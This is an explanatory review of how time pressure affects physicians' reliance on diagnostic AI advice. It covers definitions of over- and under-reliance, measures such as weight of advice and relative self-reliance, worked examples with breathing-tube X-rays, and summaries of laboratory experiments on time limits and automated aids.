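# Time pressure and physicians' reliance on diagnostic AI

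## What counts as relying too much or too little on a diagnostic AI?

Diagnostic AI is software that gives a physician a finding, probability or measurement for a particular patient. Much of it uses computer vision to read medical images such as X-rays, scans and microscope slides of tissue. The physician still makes the diagnosis, and may follow the software when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. People often worry that physicians who are short of time will follow it too readily, and hope that enough time would prevent this. To test either idea, researchers need to define "too readily" and find a way to measure it.

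When a patient in intensive care has a new breathing tube, a physician checks on a chest X-ray where the tube ends. The tip should lie 3 to 7 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides towards the two lungs. A tube that sits too low may send air to only one lung, and one that sits too high may leak or slip out. GE HealthCare sells a tool for this check, which Novak and colleagues (2025) tested with clinicians from British hospitals. The tool outlines the tube on the X-ray, marks the carina and displays the distance between the two. The physician judges whether the tube needs moving.

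Suppose the display reads 4 cm. The tube is fine if the software has marked the carina correctly. But if it has marked some other structure, the tip may be 1.5 cm above the carina, and a physician who accepts the figure leaves the patient with a misplaced tube. To check the figure, the physician has to spend time and effort looking closely at the image and perhaps measuring the distance by hand.

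Some tools also give a verdict. *AI inspects endotracheal tube placement on chest X-rays*, in Radiology Business, describes one that shows "Found" when the tip is in the safe zone, "Position Alert" when the tip is misplaced or the software cannot locate the safe zone, and "Not Found". Among patients who had a tube, only 42% of its alerts were right. The evaluators had set a lower accuracy target for alerts than for all-clears because they thought it crucial to catch misplaced tubes. A physician who overrides half of these alerts may therefore be using the tool well, and just counting how often physicians agree with it would be misleading.

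Physicians can receive advice before, during or after their own reading. Software may flag an X-ray in the work queue before anyone has opened it. An overlay like the one for breathing tubes sits on the image from the start. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes a breast-screening procedure in which the reader examined the mammogram first and only then looked at the computer's prompts. A reader who had already decided to recall a woman for further tests was not supposed to drop the recall because of the prompts.

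### Reliance and its errors

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the AI's advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish reliance, a behaviour that an observer can record, from trust, which is an attitude. People may follow the advice of a bank adviser they distrust because they think it is their best option, or reject one recommendation from an adviser they generally trust. Similarly, Alberdi and colleagues report that computer prompts in breast screening swayed decisions even though users reported mistrusting the tool. Records of decisions therefore measure reliance better than questionnaires about trust do.

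Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) give this as one common definition of appropriate reliance and add that the research literature has not defined the term well.

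Part of the difficulty is that reliance is judged in hindsight. The physician looking at "4 cm" does not know whether the figure is right, and a physician who always follows a tool that is right 95 times in 100 will over-rely in the other five cases, possibly with no means of spotting them. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect, from systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise. For example, a tool might mismark the carina whenever a second tube crosses the image. If every error were random, the most accurate policy would be always to follow either the physician or the tool, whichever is better on average. Judging case by case improves accuracy only where the physician has some way of telling good advice from bad, and using it generally takes time.

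Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions* that it can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the physician acts on wrong advice, such as the false 4 cm. In an error of omission, the physician misses a problem because the software did not flag it, as when no "Position Alert" appears and the physician moves on to the next patient.

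Omission is harder to study because nothing on the screen prompts a decision. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical decision support, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of reading a missing alert as evidence that the patient is safe, regardless of how often the software has missed findings. The framework presents this as a theoretical construct, so it identifies a behavior to study but does not report how common it is.

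Anchoring is staying too close to the first figure or answer one has seen. It can lead to over-reliance even when the physician checks the AI's answer. For example, if the AI shows "4 cm" and the true size is 1.5 cm, a physician who remeasures may settle on 3.5 cm, which is still too close to the AI's figure. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on advice as an aspect of automation bias. Anchoring can also lead to under-reliance if a physician measures first, stays too close to that measurement and rejects a correct figure from the AI.

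Alberdi and colleagues also object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a complacent user. A tool that produces many false prompts can use up a reader's time and attention, and the reader may then miss a cancer without having deferred to the tool. The objection is fair, so it is safest to use the term only to mean that someone followed wrong advice, without assuming why.

### Time limits, time pressure and caseload

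"Lack of time" can mean several things. A time limit is a deadline for a task, such as a countdown on the screen. Time pressure is the strain of having less time than the task seems to need. Caseload is the number of patients or images a physician must deal with in a shift.

A time limit creates pressure only if it is short relative to the time people would otherwise take. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, a protocol by van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2019), shows how experimenters can account for this. The team planned to give clinicians and final-year medical students 3, 6 or 9 minutes to answer a clinical question using a literature search engine, which is a different kind of tool from an image reader. Clinicians in an earlier study had needed 6.1 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1 minutes, so the team expected the 3-minute limit to create time pressure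 on 84% of questions and the 6-minute limit on only 50%. If experimenters set a time limit without checking how long people would otherwise take, or how hurried they felt, the limit may not have produced much time pressure.

Pressure can arise without a deadline. Rosbach and colleagues tested pathologists against a countdown, but they acknowledge that in clinical practice the pressure usually comes from high case volumes. A physician with forty X-rays waiting has no fixed time limit for each one and can choose where to save time. A countdown removes that choice, so findings from one setting may not apply to the other.

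### Measuring movement towards a number

When the advice is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the AI's estimate that one moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a physician first measures 6 cm, the AI displays 2 cm, and the physician settles on 4 cm. The weight of advice is (4 − 6) / (2 − 6) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the physician kept the original measurement, and 1 means the physician adopted the AI's figure.

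The ratio can leave the range from 0 to 1. If the physician overshoots and settles on 1 cm, it is 1.25. If the physician moves away from the advice, to 7 cm, it is −0.25. Researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly people really reacted. And when the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Rosbach and colleagues use a normalised version to deal with the out-of-range values:

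normalised weight of advice = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

For the physician who settles on 4 cm, this formula again gives 0.5, and its result always stays between 0 and 1. However, it doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. The physician who moved away, from 6 to 7 cm, scores 1/6, or about 0.17, which looks like mild reliance. A physician whose first estimate matched the advice exactly and who then moved away from it scores even higher, at 0.5. The formula is undefined only when all three figures are identical, and Rosbach and colleagues left those cases out.

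Neither version shows whether the reliance was appropriate. Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, and Rosbach and colleagues cite work that treats a weight of about 0.5 as generally rational for well-meant, independent advice. They also cite an average weight of about 0.3 in advice-taking research generally, and 0.54 among general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk. By that standard, people commonly give advice too little weight. But in the tube example, if the true value is 2 cm, a physician who gives the advice a weight of 0.5 still estimates 4 cm and doesn't move the tube. How much a shift matters depends on whether it crosses the threshold for changing treatment.

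### Measuring changes of answer

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the tube is misplaced, researchers count how often people change their answers. The simplest measures don't account for who was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the AI, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. A high switch fraction is good only if the AI was usually right in those disagreements.

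A negative consultation occurs when a physician changes a correct initial judgement to a wrong one after wrong AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues calculate the rate by dividing the number of negative consultations by the number of all AI-aided readings, and they quote rates of 6% to 11% from earlier medical research. Most of these readings could not result in a negative consultation, because the AI was right or the physician was wrong to begin with. A more accurate tool will therefore lower the rate even if physicians resist wrong advice no better than before.

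Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem with two rates, each confined to cases where reliance could change the result:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the right answer / all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues ran an experiment in which laypeople tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They did not vary the time participants had. Participants who saw the AI's advice without an explanation accepted correct advice in about 30% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer about 72% of the time when the advice was wrong, so they under-relied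 on the AI more than they over-relied on it.

Both rates leave out cases in which the AI confirmed the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used these two rates, while another ten used an older scheme based only on the advice and the final answer. Under the older scheme, a physician who was initially wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong has over-relied. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude that physician. Two studies can therefore report different over-reliance rates for the same behaviour.

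Calculating the two rates also requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Participants gave an answer first in 20 of the 22 studies, and they were novices in 20 of the 22. A physician who sees the tube overlay along with the X-ray gives no such first answer. Reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images, sometimes obtain one by having each clinician read every image unaided and then again with AI some weeks later. But people sometimes change their minds on a second reading even without AI, and the measures count some of those changes as reliance.

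Advice can also change a physician's confidence without changing the answer, an effect that none of the formulas above measures. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output (BI-RADS is the standard scale for grading breast images). Sometimes only their confidence changed, and the main reason they gave was trusting the AI over their initial judgement.

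### Two hundred cases, with time and without

An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters when studying time pressure. A physician answers a yes-or-no question about each of 200 X-rays, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. The two conditions have the same first answers and AI advice, and differ only in the time allowed for the final answer.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Right in the end, with time | Right in the end, hurried |
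|---|---|---|---|
| Both physician and AI | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Only the AI | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| Only the physician | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 171 |

Under time pressure, relative AI reliance rises from 60% to 90%, and relative self-reliance falls from 60% to 20%. The physician corrects nine more mistakes but gives up eight more right answers, so total accuracy barely changes, from 85% to 85.5%. Whether patients are better off depends on how much harm each error does, and accuracy counts all errors equally. A study of time pressure therefore has to report both reliance rates, because accuracy alone would suggest that haste did no harm.

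The other measures reflect the change unevenly. Negative consultations double from 8 to 16, but that is a rise from 4% to 8% of all readings, which looks small next to the fall in resistance from 60% to 20%. The switch fraction rises from 52% to 86%, but it doesn't show whether the extra switches helped. The older scheme counts the ten cases in which both the physician and the AI were wrong as over-reliance, so it puts over-reliance at 60% without time pressure and 87% under it, while one minus relative self-reliance gives 40% and 80%.

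Under one definition, reliance on the AI is appropriate only when the physician is hurried. Schemmer and colleagues describe behaviour with their two rates, but they reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for a team that outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. Here the physician alone is right in 160 cases and the AI alone in 170. The pair fails this test with 170 correct answers when the physician has time, but passes with 171 when the physician is hurried, even though the physician then gives way to wrong advice in 16 cases out of 20. Because the result depends on a single correct answer, there is good reason to keep the case-by-case definition when studying the effect of time.

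Real physicians can show the same split between the two rates. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer written questions, first unaided and then after seeing a text-based assistant's answer with its cited sources. The experiment did not vary how much time physicians had, and the assistant did not read images. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%. Physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 17 cases, which is 2.3% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 in which it could have happened.

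When the physicians thought that at least one source supported the assistant's answer, they accepted right advice more often (76.9% of the relevant cases, against 34% when they saw no support) but resisted wrong advice less often (34.8% against 92%). The last two figures rest on only 23 and 25 decisions, and the physicians' own ratings defined the groups, so the comparison does not prove that citations caused the difference. It does show both gains and losses, as in the invented example, in a study where average accuracy rose by nearly 12 percentage points.

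## Why would a shortage of time change how a physician uses AI advice?

A physician can accept an AI's measurement of "4 cm" on a chest X-ray in about a second, but checking it could take a minute. A physician who is short of time might skip the check and rely on the AI more, or might skip reading the AI's advice and rely on it less.

### Cutting the check

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which is about scientists who use AI, describes why people are tempted to skip checking its output. AI may produce an analysis in moments, but finding out whether it is reliable may mean reading the original sources, reproducing the result or asking another expert. That takes time even when the AI is right. If the tool is usually right, a hurried person can skip the check many times without noticing any harm. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) reports that at hackathons, where teams build software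 against the clock, participants who preferred to review AI output in small pieces accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny under pressure.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If the AI has made an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Suppose κ is 30 seconds for a wrongly marked carina. A physician who looks for 60 seconds catches 86% of the wrong marks, and one who looks for 15 seconds catches 39%. If the tool is wrong on 5% of X-rays, the share of all X-rays with an uncaught error rises from 0.7% to 3%.

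In the model, checking is also worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above κ/(c − R), where κ is the time it takes to find an error, R the time to fix it, and c the time to deal with an error that slips through. In Lijo's example, these are 5, 10 and 600 minutes, so the cut-off is 0.85%. Lijo does not include a queue of waiting patients, but one is easy to add. If the queue makes each minute of the physician's time twice as valuable, the cut-off roughly doubles, to 1.7%. The rate of uncaught errors doubles with it for someone who checks exactly as much as is worthwhile. So a busy physician may have good reason to check less, even though more errors get through.

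People seem to weigh the effort of checking AI advice against the benefits. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, participants followed wrong answers about equally often with and without an explanation from the AI. On hard mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, explanations reduced over-reliance. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced it. The five studies, with 731 participants, varied difficulty, explanations and pay but not time, and none used medical images. But if people do weigh effort against benefits, a deadline should increase over-reliance, because it makes each second of checking harder to spare.

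The increase should be largest where a check is possible but slow. Relative self-reliance, one of the two rates from the previous section, should fall because hurried physicians no longer discover that the advice is wrong. Extra time won't help if checking can't expose the error. *In Search of Verifiability* points out that a person who cannot check advice without redoing the whole task can only follow it blindly or disregard it.

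Some AI answers are also easier to check than others. A physician can check a suspected fracture by looking where the software has drawn a box, but checking "no fracture" means searching the whole image. If physicians in a hurry mainly cut back on the slower checks, time pressure should increase errors of omission more than errors of commission.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts, but interruptions and more complex tasks did not make either problem worse. Although interruptions differ from deadlines, this result suggests that making someone's work harder does not always increase over-reliance.

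### Staying close to the displayed figure

Anchoring can affect even a physician who checks the AI's figure. On the usual theory, people start from the figure they have seen and adjust it until the result seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so a hurried person should stop sooner. Suppose the display reads 4 cm and the true distance is 1.5 cm. With time, a physician might adjust down to 2.5 cm, which is below the safe range, and move the tube. A hurried physician might stop at 3.2 cm and leave the tube in place.

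If time pressure strengthens anchoring, a hurried physician who sees the AI's figure first should be pulled partly towards it, whereas one who skips the check adopts it outright. The pull helps when the AI is right and the physician's own estimate would have been poor. If the physician measured first and is anchored on that measurement, haste should instead increase under-reliance on the AI. The evidence that haste strengthens anchoring is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of AI-assisted predictions of student performance in which people with less time adjusted less, but also a study of consumer price judgements that found no significant effect of time pressure.

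### Looking at less evidence

People under a deadline also tend to consult fewer sources of information. In their protocol, van der Vegt and colleagues cite experiments in which people under time pressure used fewer attributes to decide and gave more weight to negative ones. Search engine users under time pressure opened fewer documents and spent more time on the results page. In a study of 34 general practitioners in Greece, those under time pressure asked fewer questions about symptoms and examined the patient less thoroughly.

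A physician who normally considers the image, the patient's history, an earlier scan and the AI's finding may skip some of these when short of time, which gives the rest more influence. The physician will probably still consider an AI finding displayed on the image, but may skip an earlier scan that has to be opened separately. This leads to over-reliance when the skipped evidence would have revealed the AI's mistake. If hurried people give more weight to bad news, they may also respond more strongly to an alert than to an all-clear, though the experiments behind that idea did not test AI alerts.

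It is hard to predict which evidence people will drop when rushed. *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* compared two simple strategies, going by the single best cue and counting how many cues favour each option. Time pressure disrupted the best-cue strategy more in one experiment and the counting strategy more in another. The effect of haste therefore depends on how the task presents information as well as how much it presents.

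A narrower search can also make people worse at using a tool meant to supply evidence. In van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, medical students and clinicians who felt very short of time gained less from a literature search engine and more often changed right answers to wrong ones. The researchers grouped answers by how hurried participants said they felt, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

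### Skipping the advice

Using AI advice can itself take time. A physician may have to open a separate window, wait for a result, read a paragraph of reasoning or work out why the AI disagrees with them. A hurried physician can save that time by ignoring the AI. Under-reliance should then become more common, but relative self-reliance should rise, because a physician who never reads the advice cannot be misled when it is wrong.

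People may need time to consider even very short advice. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed laypeople X-rays with a one-line opinion on whether a bone was broken. In the first experiment, participants took 90 milliseconds longer to respond when the opinion was labeled as coming from an AI than when it was labeled as coming from other people, although they agreed with both about equally often. The researchers concluded that participants wanted more evidence before responding to the AI. The delay is too small to matter in a hospital, and the experiment did not compare time limits, but it shows that people can be more hesitant about an AI's advice without rejecting it more often.

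Whether time pressure increases or reduces reliance on AI advice should therefore depend on both the time needed to take in the advice and the time needed to check it. The "4 cm" on the X-ray takes almost no time to read but a while to check, so haste should increase reliance on it. A two-page report in another program takes a long time to read, so haste should reduce reliance on it. This may be one reason why laboratory studies of time pressure have found both more and less reliance on automation, and why clinicians sometimes ignore tools that add to their work.

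### An advisor or a trigger

Psychologists have also modelled how advice affects a decision. In an evidence accumulation model, each possible answer has a running total of evidence, and the person gives the answer whose total reaches a threshold first. A lower threshold means faster decisions but more mistakes, because a smaller amount of misleading evidence is enough to reach it.

*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways automated advice can affect these totals. It can slow the total for the answer it opposes, in which case the person must still gather enough evidence from the task itself to reach a decision. Or it can add directly to the total for the answer it recommends, which may then cross the threshold with little evidence from the task.

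Suppose a breathing tube is misplaced, the AI wrongly indicates that it is fine, and a physician decides once either answer has 10 units of evidence. The image supplies 2 units a second for "misplaced" and 1 for "fine", so without AI the physician correctly answers "misplaced" after 5 seconds. If the advice slows the "misplaced" total to 1.5 units a second, the physician is still right but takes 6.7 seconds. If the advice instead adds 2 units a second to the "fine" total, the physician wrongly answers "fine" after 3.3 seconds.

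Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) tested the distinction in *Automated decision aids*, using a simulated air traffic task in which people judged whether two aircraft would come too close. Participants used the aid mainly as an advisor when it was right 75% of the time, but added its advice directly to the evidence, as with a trigger, when it was right 95% of the time. As in the tube example, participants who correctly rejected wrong advice took longer than they did on matched cases without an aid. The experiment varied the aid's reliability, but not how much time people had.

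An experiment without AI suggests how time pressure could matter. In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) asked pathologists and students to classify single white blood cells as cancerous or not, with either 1 or 5 seconds to answer. The researchers fitted an accumulation model to the answers and found that both groups needed less evidence to decide when hurried. In separate rounds, a red dot sometimes warned that the next cell was probably cancerous. The dot was right 65% of the time, and it shifted participants' starting point slightly toward answering "cancerous".

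The researchers did not combine the dot with the one-second limit, but in the model a head start matters more when the threshold is low. In the tube example, suppose the AI's display gives "fine" a head start of 4 units. With a threshold of 10, "misplaced" still wins, taking 5 seconds while "fine" takes 6. If haste lowers the threshold to 6, "fine" wins, taking 2 seconds while "misplaced" takes 3. The physician makes a mistake they would have avoided with more time, although the AI and the image are the same.

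Time pressure could also lead physicians to add an AI's advice directly to the evidence for a diagnosis. Strickland and colleagues report that people start using an aid's advice this way when the aid is more reliable than they are. A deadline can create that situation by making the person less reliable, and it may then be sensible to rely on the aid more.

### How much more reliance is right?

Suppose a physician and an AI each estimate a percentage, such as the share of cells on a slide that are cancerous. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The physician combines the two figures by giving the AI a weight of w and their own estimate a weight of 1 − w. The variance, which is the average squared error here, is

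combined variance = (1 − w)² × human variance + w² × AI variance

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

best weight on the AI = human variance / (human variance + AI variance)

This is the weight of advice from the previous section, so it gives a standard for judging how people behave. If the physician and the AI both have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best weight is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.50. If haste raises the physician's standard deviation to 14, the best weight rises to 196 / (196 + 100) = 0.66. A physician who relies on the AI more when hurried may therefore be responding correctly to their own loss of accuracy.

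| Weight on the AI | Typical error with time (points) | Typical error when hurried (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.50 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.66 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| 0.90 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The benefit of adjusting is small, though. Raising the weight from 0.50 to 0.66 cuts the hurried physician's typical error from 8.6 points to 8.1. Raising it to 0.90 increases the error to 9.1, and any weight above about 0.82 is worse than not adjusting at all.

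Even if hurried physicians give the AI's advice the best possible weight, they move further towards its figure than they would with more time, including when that figure is wrong. Over-reliance can therefore increase in particular cases while average accuracy improves. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found something similar in laypeople. The aid improved their accuracy most when they had the least time, but its mistakes still misled them.

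### Does haste hurt physicians more than AI?

The case for relying more on the AI when time is short depends on haste making the physician, but not the AI, less accurate. An image-reading tool gives the same output however much time the physician has, so the main uncertainty is how much accuracy the physician loses.

*The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 obstetrics and gynaecology residents in Messina, Italy, with eight language models. Each answered 60 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases, half in English and half in Italian, with a time limit on 20 of them. The residents' score fell from 73.2% on the untimed questions to 49.6% on the timed ones. The models' score fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The models' lead grew from under 4 percentage points to about 18.

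If a resident's errors and a model's errors were independent, then among the questions that only one of them answered correctly, the model would be right in 55% of cases without a time limit and 68% with one. A resident who had seen the model's answers would therefore have had more reason to switch to them when hurried.

But the timed questions were also harder, so the time limit did not cause the whole drop. Martinelli and colleagues adjusted for this by multiplying the residents' timed score by 1.139, which raised it to 56.5%. This multiplier equals the ratio between the models' two scores, so they in effect assumed that the models' whole decline came from harder questions and that those questions were harder for residents to the same degree. The residents still lost nearly 17 points after the adjustment, but giving the same questions to two groups of residents, one with a time limit and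 one without, would have better isolated the limit's effect.

The study varied time and tested physicians in training, but it used written questions, and no AI read an image. The residents and models answered separately, so the results do not show whether any resident would have followed a model's advice. The researchers used those separate answers to project how much AI would help residents in each year of training. They tested the models in 2024, and newer ones may do better.

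The harm from reading medical images in a hurry probably depends on the type of scan. According to *Computed tomographic colonography*, radiologists may be able to read single X-rays quickly with relatively little loss of accuracy, but rushing often does harm when they read complex studies such as CT scans. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, radiologists did better than chance on chest X-rays shown for only a fifth of a second, though they improved when given half a second. A rushed radiologist may therefore have reason to rely only a little more on AI for a simple X-ray, but considerably more for a CT scan.

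### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the physician and the AI make independent errors. In the PERFORM study, residents tended to miss the same questions as the three best models, with a correlation of 0.67. A blurred image could mislead both a physician and an AI. When errors overlap, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that they are right, and averaging their estimates helps less.

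Suppose the hurried physician's errors have a standard deviation of 14, the AI's have one of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The best weight on the AI rises to 0.81, but the combined estimate's errors have a standard deviation of 9.7, barely better than the AI's 10. The physician's estimate adds little because it repeats many of the AI's mistakes. Anchoring can create the same problem. If the physician has already seen the AI's figure when making an "independent" estimate, averaging the two counts the AI's estimate twice.

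The formula also depends on the AI's accuracy on the cases at hand, which the physician may not know. A tool that was accurate in testing may do worse on images from a different scanner. If its standard deviation rises from 10 to 20 without anyone noticing, a hurried physician who still gives it a weight of 0.66 has a typical error of about 14, which is no better than ignoring the AI. The best weight would be 0.33, but the physician would have to check some of the tool's answers to discover this, and a hurried physician is likely to have cut those checks.

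## What have laboratory experiments found about time limits and automated advice?

Psychologists have studied automated advice under time pressure since at least 2008, mostly with tasks that volunteers can learn in a few minutes, such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. These experiments varied how much time people had or how fast work arrived. None of them tested physicians or an AI that reads medical images, though one had people search a simulated medical image. Researchers usually simulated the advice so they could set how often it was wrong.

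### Haste as a cure for ignoring good advice

The early work was about under-reliance, beginning with *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid, and varied both the time available and the aid's reliability. Participants with less time depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

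Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, explain why time pressure improved people's performance with a highly reliable aid in earlier work. People with enough time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it would have done alone, whereas hurried people tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

Time pressure that keeps people from overruling an automated aid improves their decisions only if most of the overruling would have been mistaken. Suppose, as an invented example, that an aid is right in 95 of 100 cases. A person with plenty of time overrules it 15 times, correcting 3 of its mistakes but spoiling 12 right answers, and ends up with 86 right. A person with no time to overrule it gets 95 right. If the aid is right in only 60 cases, the person with time might correct 28 mistakes and spoil 12 right answers, ending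 up with 76 right, while the hurried person gets 60.

Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped much more when the targets were hard to find than when they were easy, presumably because a person who sees the target at once has little to gain from an aid. So even in the experiments most favourable to time pressure, the benefit depended on a good aid and a hard task.

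### Advice before or after one's own look

Two experiments with luggage X-rays found no benefit from time pressure. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each bag, and they worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. In one experiment, the advice appeared before they inspected the bag, and time pressure harmed performance whether or not people had an aid. In the other, participants inspected the bag, saw the advice and then decided, and time pressure harmed only the performance of people without an aid. Most combinations of person and aid did worse than the aid alone.

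A likely explanation is that seeing the advice first changes how people search. Someone who has already seen "no threat" may search less carefully, so the hurried search adds little to the advice. When people search first, they form their own opinion, and the advice can then point out what they missed. But the two orders were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

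Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). Their online participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. A second-best answer earned half a point, so the AI's average score was 70%.

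In the main experiment, 316 people each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw two clocks, one counting down the 20 minutes and the other counting down 60 seconds for each puzzle. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could continue. The others saw no clock. Some participants got no advice, some saw advice along with the puzzle, and some had to give an answer before seeing advice. A fourth group got a random mixture of these.

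| Advice | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Over-reliance, no clock | Over-reliance, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – | 86 | 44 |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |

The time limit raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the advice immediately. Among people who answered before seeing the advice, it rose only from 36% to 44%, which the researchers call a marginal increase. Under the time limit, people who answered first spent 14 seconds longer on each puzzle than those who saw the advice immediately, but the two groups' scores, 74% and 76%, did not differ significantly.

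Over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points under the time limit but did little damage. The AI's advice was wrong or second-best on 40% of puzzles, so the rise meant following poor advice on about 7 more puzzles in every hundred, and half of the poor advice still earned half a point. The AI also prevented mistakes that haste would have caused. Advice shown with the puzzle raised the average score by 11 points without a time limit and by 23 points with one.

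Swaroop and colleagues counted over-reliance whenever a participant gave the same suboptimal answer as the AI. Some participants would have chosen that answer without the AI, and those under time pressure made more mistakes of their own. The measure therefore probably overstates how much time pressure made people defer to the AI. Relative self-reliance would have been a better measure, but researchers can't calculate it for people who see the advice immediately.

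### What hurried people stop looking at

To test whether haste makes people check less, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded how much of each bag's X-ray people looked at. The 45 participants, all novices, had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. Each X-ray appeared for a fifth of a second and was then covered, and participants had to move a small window over it with the mouse to see the parts underneath. For half the bags, a green or red frame showed whether an automated aid had found a weapon. The aid was right 85% of the time.

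Participants with 10 seconds were right on 90.4% of bags, and those with 5 seconds were right on 83.7%. The shorter limit lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on bags with a weapon and by 4 points on bags without one, so haste mainly caused participants to miss weapons. Some of these misses were probably unfinished searches, because participants had been told that running out of time would count as answering "no weapon".

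Hurried participants moved the window faster. When the bag contained a weapon, they uncovered about as much of the image as people with more time. When it didn't, they stopped searching sooner, and people with the aid also stopped sooner than people without it. This fits the prediction that people in a hurry cut back most on confirming that nothing is there.

However, the hurried participants did not rely on the aid any more than the others did. Rieger and colleagues suggest this was because the time limits were much looser than in the earlier drone experiments and the aid was not very good. Participants did slightly worse with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

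Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used a similar method with a better aid. Participants searched for letters hidden in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made them worse at telling whether a target was there, but only when they worked without the aid. They searched less when hurried, and also when they had the aid, which suggests they were accepting its recommendations without checking thoroughly.

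The search records suggest that the aid partly replaced hurried participants' own searching, although the accuracy results alone would suggest that it had protected them from the effects of haste. This substitution is harmless until the aid makes a mistake. Participants also remained less accurate than the aid alone, however much time they had. They would have matched the aid by accepting every recommendation, so they must have overruled some correct advice. The same people can evidently check too little and ignore good advice on the same task.

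### Which part of the decision is hurried?

A person who receives advice after seeing a case needs time to examine the case and then time to decide how to use the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two periods separately. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time they had to examine the case depended on the task.

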